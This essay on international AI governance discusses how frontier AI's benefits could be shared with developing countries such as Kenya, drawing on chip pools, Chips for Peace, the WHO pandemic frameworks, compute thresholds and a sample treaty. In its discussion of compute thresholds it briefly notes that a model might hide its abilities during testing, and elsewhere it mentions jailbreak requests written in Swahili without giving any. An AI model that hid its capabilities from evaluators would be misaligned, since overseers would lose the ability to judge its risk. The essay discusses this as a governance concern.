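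The method of payment therefore matters as well as the amount. The United Nations report *Innovative voluntary financing options for artificial intelligence capacity-building* (Guterres, 2025) sorts countries into five tiers, from "AI nascent" to "AI developers". It predicts little private investment in the lowest two tiers and suggests that countries there combine a small amount of local compute with cloud services, which aid or philanthropy could finance. Many would need help with planning first, since 84% of the least developed countries had no national AI strategy in 2024.

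According to Digital Watch's *UN Secretary-General report outlines voluntary financing options for AI capacity building*, the options include:

- *Performance-based grants*, which pay when a country reaches agreed results.
- *AI development bonds*, which raise money now against donors' later pledges.
- *Conditional debt forgiveness*, in which a country spends on AI capacity what it would have paid its creditors.

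Performance-based grants make it harder to waste money, but they require the poor country to act first, which is a bad fit for a government that doubts it will be paid. Bonds provide the money up front and leave investors with the risk that donors default, though investors will charge for that risk. Debt forgiveness does nothing for a poor country with little debt, but it may be the most credible of the three, because a creditor that has legally cancelled a debt can't easily revive it.

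### Regional pools of chips

Participants at the Bridgetown summit proposed that governments, businesses and philanthropies give every country a basic level of computing power through shared regional pools of chips, according to Xinhua. Pooling makes sense because most small countries could not make full use of 1,000 chips.

Suppose East African governments shared a pool of that size. Adapting a model with 7 billion parameters to Swahili, using a billion tokens of text, takes a single H100 a little over a day. The pool could finish roughly 800 such projects daily, far more than the region's universities are likely to need, and its spare capacity could run models for clinics and schools.

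But the same pool, working as one machine, could perform 10²⁴ operations in 12 days at full speed, or perhaps a month in practice. The MIRI draft would allow no new training run to use more than that many operations. Limiting each project to 64 chips and reviewing larger requests would deal with most of the danger, because a single project would then need at least six months to reach 10²⁴ operations, which would give somebody time to notice.

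The pool's location is likely to cause more argument. If Kenya hosted it, Uganda and Tanzania might suspect that Kenyan companies would get the best hours. A joint board and a written agreement on each country's share of computing time would help. The chips would still come from foreign suppliers, so a pool in a country that needed an American licence for them could wait a long time for replacements.

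### Chips for Peace and the Oxford framework

O'Keefe's later proposal, "Chips for Peace", published in Lawfare in 2024, ties benefit sharing to safety. The name recalls Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. The United States and its allies would form a group whose members commit to regulate frontier AI at home, share the benefits of safe systems with the world, especially with countries that would otherwise gain little, and work together to stop non-members from undercutting the first two commitments. The allies have the means to stop non-members because they control most of the supply chain for advanced chips.

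The proposal gives a country a reason to join other than fear of exclusion. But the founders would write the terms, and what they call non-proliferation may look to other countries like a club of suppliers controlling access. The comparison with nuclear aid also calls for some caution. Nuclear aid was less risky when it was limited to uses such as medicine, but chips can easily be switched from a safe use to a riskier one. A thousand chips running a diagnostic model resemble a hospital's radiation machine, but the same chips training a new model are closer to an enrichment plant.

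*AI Benefit-Sharing Framework* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2025), published by Oxford's AI governance initiative, defines benefit sharing as fair distribution of AI's gains "under conditions of safety". The framework combines redistribution of economic gains, technology transfer with capacity building, and non-proliferation of dangerous capabilities. It also considers what developing countries would need in place before they could use what they received.

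On this view, countries take on safety duties as part of sharing AI's benefits instead of as a condition for receiving them. The difference is partly presentation, because either approach might bar a Kenyan laboratory from releasing a dangerous biological AI model. But Kenya's government could more easily defend that restriction to its parliament as a duty that every member accepts than as a condition of aid.

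### Dependence, coercion and misuse

Shared AI can become a way to control the countries that rely on it. Dennis and colleagues warn that a country might build its public services around a shared model and then give in to the provider's demands when threatened with losing access. In June 2026, the American government showed that it could withdraw a model from the whole world in a day, even if it wasn't trying to pressure other countries.

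Kenya will probably depend on foreign models whether or not anyone shares them, though, and an ordinary commercial contract may offer even less protection. A good agreement could reduce the risk by requiring six months' notice before a provider withdraws a model, except in an emergency, and by funding an open-weight substitute that runs on the regional pool. This would work well for a tax office's chatbot but less well for a task that only the newest models could do.

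Conditions can also be coercive from the start. According to Dennis and colleagues, a powerful state might restrict a technology that would otherwise have spread through trade, then offer to ease the restriction in exchange for concessions. The US chip quotas of January 2025 came close to this, because a government could double its quota by aligning its security policies with Washington's. Other conditions could require the recipient to use only the donor's cloud services or forbid it from developing competing models.

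A useful test of a condition on aid is whether it would still make sense if the donor had no companies of its own. A ban on training models that help design viruses would pass, but a requirement to buy Microsoft's cloud services would not. Donors could also attach no conditions to the most basic help, such as teachers and clinic software.

The best reason for attaching conditions is the danger of misuse, since more users means more potential attackers. Dennis and colleagues suggest safeguards such as providing access through a monitored interface and having cloud providers classify customers' workloads to detect risky training. But this monitoring would also let a foreign company or government watch what Kenyan researchers do. Dennis and colleagues acknowledge a "fundamental tension" between outside controls and the independence that sharing is supposed to promote. Having the East African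 pool's own staff do the monitoring, under rules the donors had approved, might satisfy both sides reasonably well.

Sharing technology could speed up an AI race. Dennis and colleagues cite theoretical work in which a country that is behind receives technology and comes to think it could win, so it races when it would otherwise have given up. This might apply to India in a few years, but 1,000 chips would not lead Kenya to try to compete with OpenAI.

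Markets alone may spread AI to poor countries, as they did mobile phones, but AI will probably reach software developers in Nairobi long before it reaches a village clinic. Prices are falling quickly, and people in over 150 countries have downloaded open-weight models. But a study that Dennis and colleagues cite found that 47% of city dwellers in sub-Saharan Africa had internet access, compared with 12% of people in rural areas.

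The most worrying objection is that sharing may be most contentious when AI matters most strategically, as Dennis and colleagues expect. A promise of access in 2030 may therefore be weakest when Kenya needs it most, which is another reason to prefer payment in advance.

### The closest test: sharing viruses and vaccines

Public health has had a similar bargain for years. When a new strain of a disease appears, the affected country sends samples to laboratories abroad. Companies then use the samples to develop vaccines that the country may not be able to afford.

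In early 2007 Indonesia, which had more deaths from H5N1 bird flu than any other country, stopped sending samples to the World Health Organization (WHO). Its health minister, Siti Fadilah Supari, had learned that an Australian company was developing a vaccine from an Indonesian strain without Indonesia's permission. The refusal was dangerous because foreign laboratories were less likely to notice if the virus began to spread easily between people. But it also led WHO's members to open negotiations, and in 2011 they adopted the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework.

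The framework works through binding contracts, although it is not a treaty. A vaccine maker that wants samples from WHO's laboratory network must accept at least two commitments from a list. For example, it can promise to donate at least 10% of the vaccine it makes during a pandemic, or to reserve at least 10% for sale at affordable prices. Companies that use the network also pay about half its running costs, which has given WHO roughly $28 million a year for preparedness. This money has been the most reliable part of the bargain. The vaccine promises remain untested because there has been no flu pandemic since 2009–2010.

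COVID-19 was caused by a coronavirus, so the framework did not apply. Rich countries ordered most of the early vaccine doses in advance. COVAX, the international programme for sharing vaccines, aimed to supply 2 billion doses by the end of 2021 but delivered fewer than half of them. By then about three-quarters of people in high-income countries had received at least one dose, compared with fewer than one in ten in low-income countries.

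Rich countries were only partly to blame for the failure. COVAX had relied heavily on the Serum Institute of India, and when infections surged in India in March 2021, the Indian government largely stopped vaccine exports for about eight months. A contract with a company evidently offers little protection if that company's government blocks delivery. Kenya would face the same problem if Anthropic promised it access to a model and the US Commerce Department overruled the promise.

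Openness also hurt the countries that practiced it. South African scientists announced the Omicron variant in November 2021, and within days dozens of countries had banned flights from southern Africa. Suppliers could similarly cut off a government's access after it reported a serious AI incident, before investigating what happened. An AI safety agreement should prohibit this, at least when the reporting country did not cause the incident.

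Governments tried to correct these failures with the Pandemic Agreement, which WHO members adopted on 20 May 2025. In a pandemic, participating manufacturers would set aside 20% of their vaccines, medicines and tests for WHO and donate at least half of that share. The agreement is meant to be legally binding, but it cannot open for signature until members finish an annex on sharing pathogens and benefits.

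Governments had planned to finish the annex by May 2026. That June, WHO appealed to them to complete it in its *Open letter to leaders of G7, G20, BRICS and all nations* (2026). They met again in July and agreed that they needed more talks, according to WHO (2026). In September, one of the accord's negotiators warned against further delay, as Health Policy Watch's *Pandemic Agreement Negotiator Warns Against Losing Momentum* (2026) reports. Governments now aim to finish the annex in time for the World Health Assembly in May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

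The dispute is largely about details that determine whether the bargain works. In *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, Ramakrishnan (2026) reports that the September session reached no consensus on which pathogens the system should cover or which laboratories and databases should take part. The databases matter because a company can now design a vaccine from a virus's genetic code without receiving a sample. If anyone can download the code anonymously, nobody knows whom to ask for vaccines in return. Some delegates told Ramakrishnan that they saw no reason to rush.

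Kenya could face the same problem with AI. If it published a list of Swahili requests that defeat a model's safeguards, every developer could use the list for free, so Kenya should agree on payment before publishing it.

The larger difference is in bargaining power. Indonesia had virus samples that the rest of the world needed, but most developing countries have nothing comparable in AI. If Kenya stopped reporting incidents, it would have little effect on OpenAI. The health record suggests that benefit sharing can win cooperation, but Indonesia had to withhold its samples to get a share of the benefits.

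### Who should have duties, and when?

Lighter duties might win more support than aid does, since they cost donors almost nothing. But it is hard to lighten them without creating places where dangerous models go untested.

A compute threshold is a better guide to danger than a revenue threshold, which mainly protects small companies. The EU's AI Act, for example, presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses systemic risk, and lets officials change the figure. An international agreement could use both, requiring tests based on a model's compute or measured abilities and using the developer's revenue to determine who pays for them. A small Indian company with a dangerous model would have to test it, but the fund would pay.

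Any fixed compute threshold also goes out of date. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling by two-thirds a year, what takes 10²⁶ operations now will take about 1.2 × 10²⁴ in four years. The East African pool could do that in two weeks at full speed. Lowering the threshold would keep up with the danger but cover more university laboratories each year. Measuring what a model can do would be fairer but harder, and a model might hide its abilities in a test.

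Phased duties worked well for ozone because another ten years of old refrigerators in India did limited harm, but delaying tests of frontier models by ten years could do a great deal of harm. Developing countries should therefore get more time for administrative duties, such as registering chips and passing laws, but no exemption from testing once one of their developers trains a model that could cause a catastrophe. The testing requirement would affect almost none of them today.

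If the United States and China open their data centres to inspectors before duties begin for countries such as Kenya, a company could move a training run to one of those countries to avoid inspection. To prevent that, each company's home government should remain responsible for the company's frontier training anywhere in the world.

Inspections that include powerful countries have a precedent, though not a very reassuring one. In December 1967, to help win over countries such as West Germany and Japan, President Johnson offered to open American civilian nuclear sites to international inspectors. The offer became a formal agreement in 1980, but the United States can exclude sites for national security reasons, and the inspectors visit few of the rest. Inspectors under an AI agreement should be able to choose which large data centres to visit, and some of them should come from countries with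 no frontier developer.

### A sample agreement for three countries

The table sketches one possible agreement, with a $3 billion fund paid out over five years. The numbers are illustrative.

| | United States | India | Kenya |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the first day | Test frontier models before release, admit inspectors, pay two years' contributions in advance | Report serious AI incidents | Name an official to receive incident warnings |
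| Later | Give six months' notice before withdrawing a model, except in emergencies | From year 2, register clusters above 10,000 H100s and identify their users | From year 3, if the money has arrived, report incidents and large chip imports |
| If a developer reaches the frontier | (already applies) | The same duties as the United States | The same duties as the United States |
| Main benefits | Inspections in China, warnings from abroad | Chip licences on published criteria, acceptance of its test results | A share of a regional pool, pay for testers, access to tested models |

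Kenya would have the easiest decision because it would take on little work before the third year. It could also keep the chips in the region and its testers' skills if the other members broke their promises. An official who thought the agreement only 20% likely to last might still reasonably recommend joining.

India would find the agreement harder to accept. It could develop its own models freely for now, but if it succeeded, it would have to admit inspectors. Its government may be reluctant to do so, having long rejected the nuclear treaty's inspections. However, India could no longer call the agreement discriminatory, because American and Chinese companies would already have the same duties. It would also value the licences because it will need many more chips.

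If countries paid in proportion to the AI compute they had acquired since 2022, the United States would pay 72% of the cost, or about $430 million a year, and China 10%, or about $60 million. Congress would probably not accept paying seven times as much as China. If the two split their combined share equally, each would pay about $245 million. A levy on chip sales might be more dependable than annual budgets. A 0.5% levy would raise $1 billion on every $200 billion of sales, though buyers in Kenya would pay some of it through higher prices.

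The agreement's weakest point is that neither India nor Kenya could make the United States keep it. American officials have repeatedly rejected international control of AI, and even if one president signed the agreement, the next could withdraw. Kenya would then lose its access to new models and have no effective way to retaliate. Putting the first two years' money in an independent account would limit the loss but not prevent it.

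If the United States broke its promises to Kenya, China could retaliate by closing its own data centres to inspectors. The United States may keep its promises to avoid this, if it values those inspections enough. But the two powers could also agree to keep inspecting each other and stop paying everyone else. To make that harder, the treaty could automatically end both countries' inspection rights if either fell a year behind on its contributions. This would tie Kenya's money to something the United States wants, but an unpaid bill could then end the inspections.
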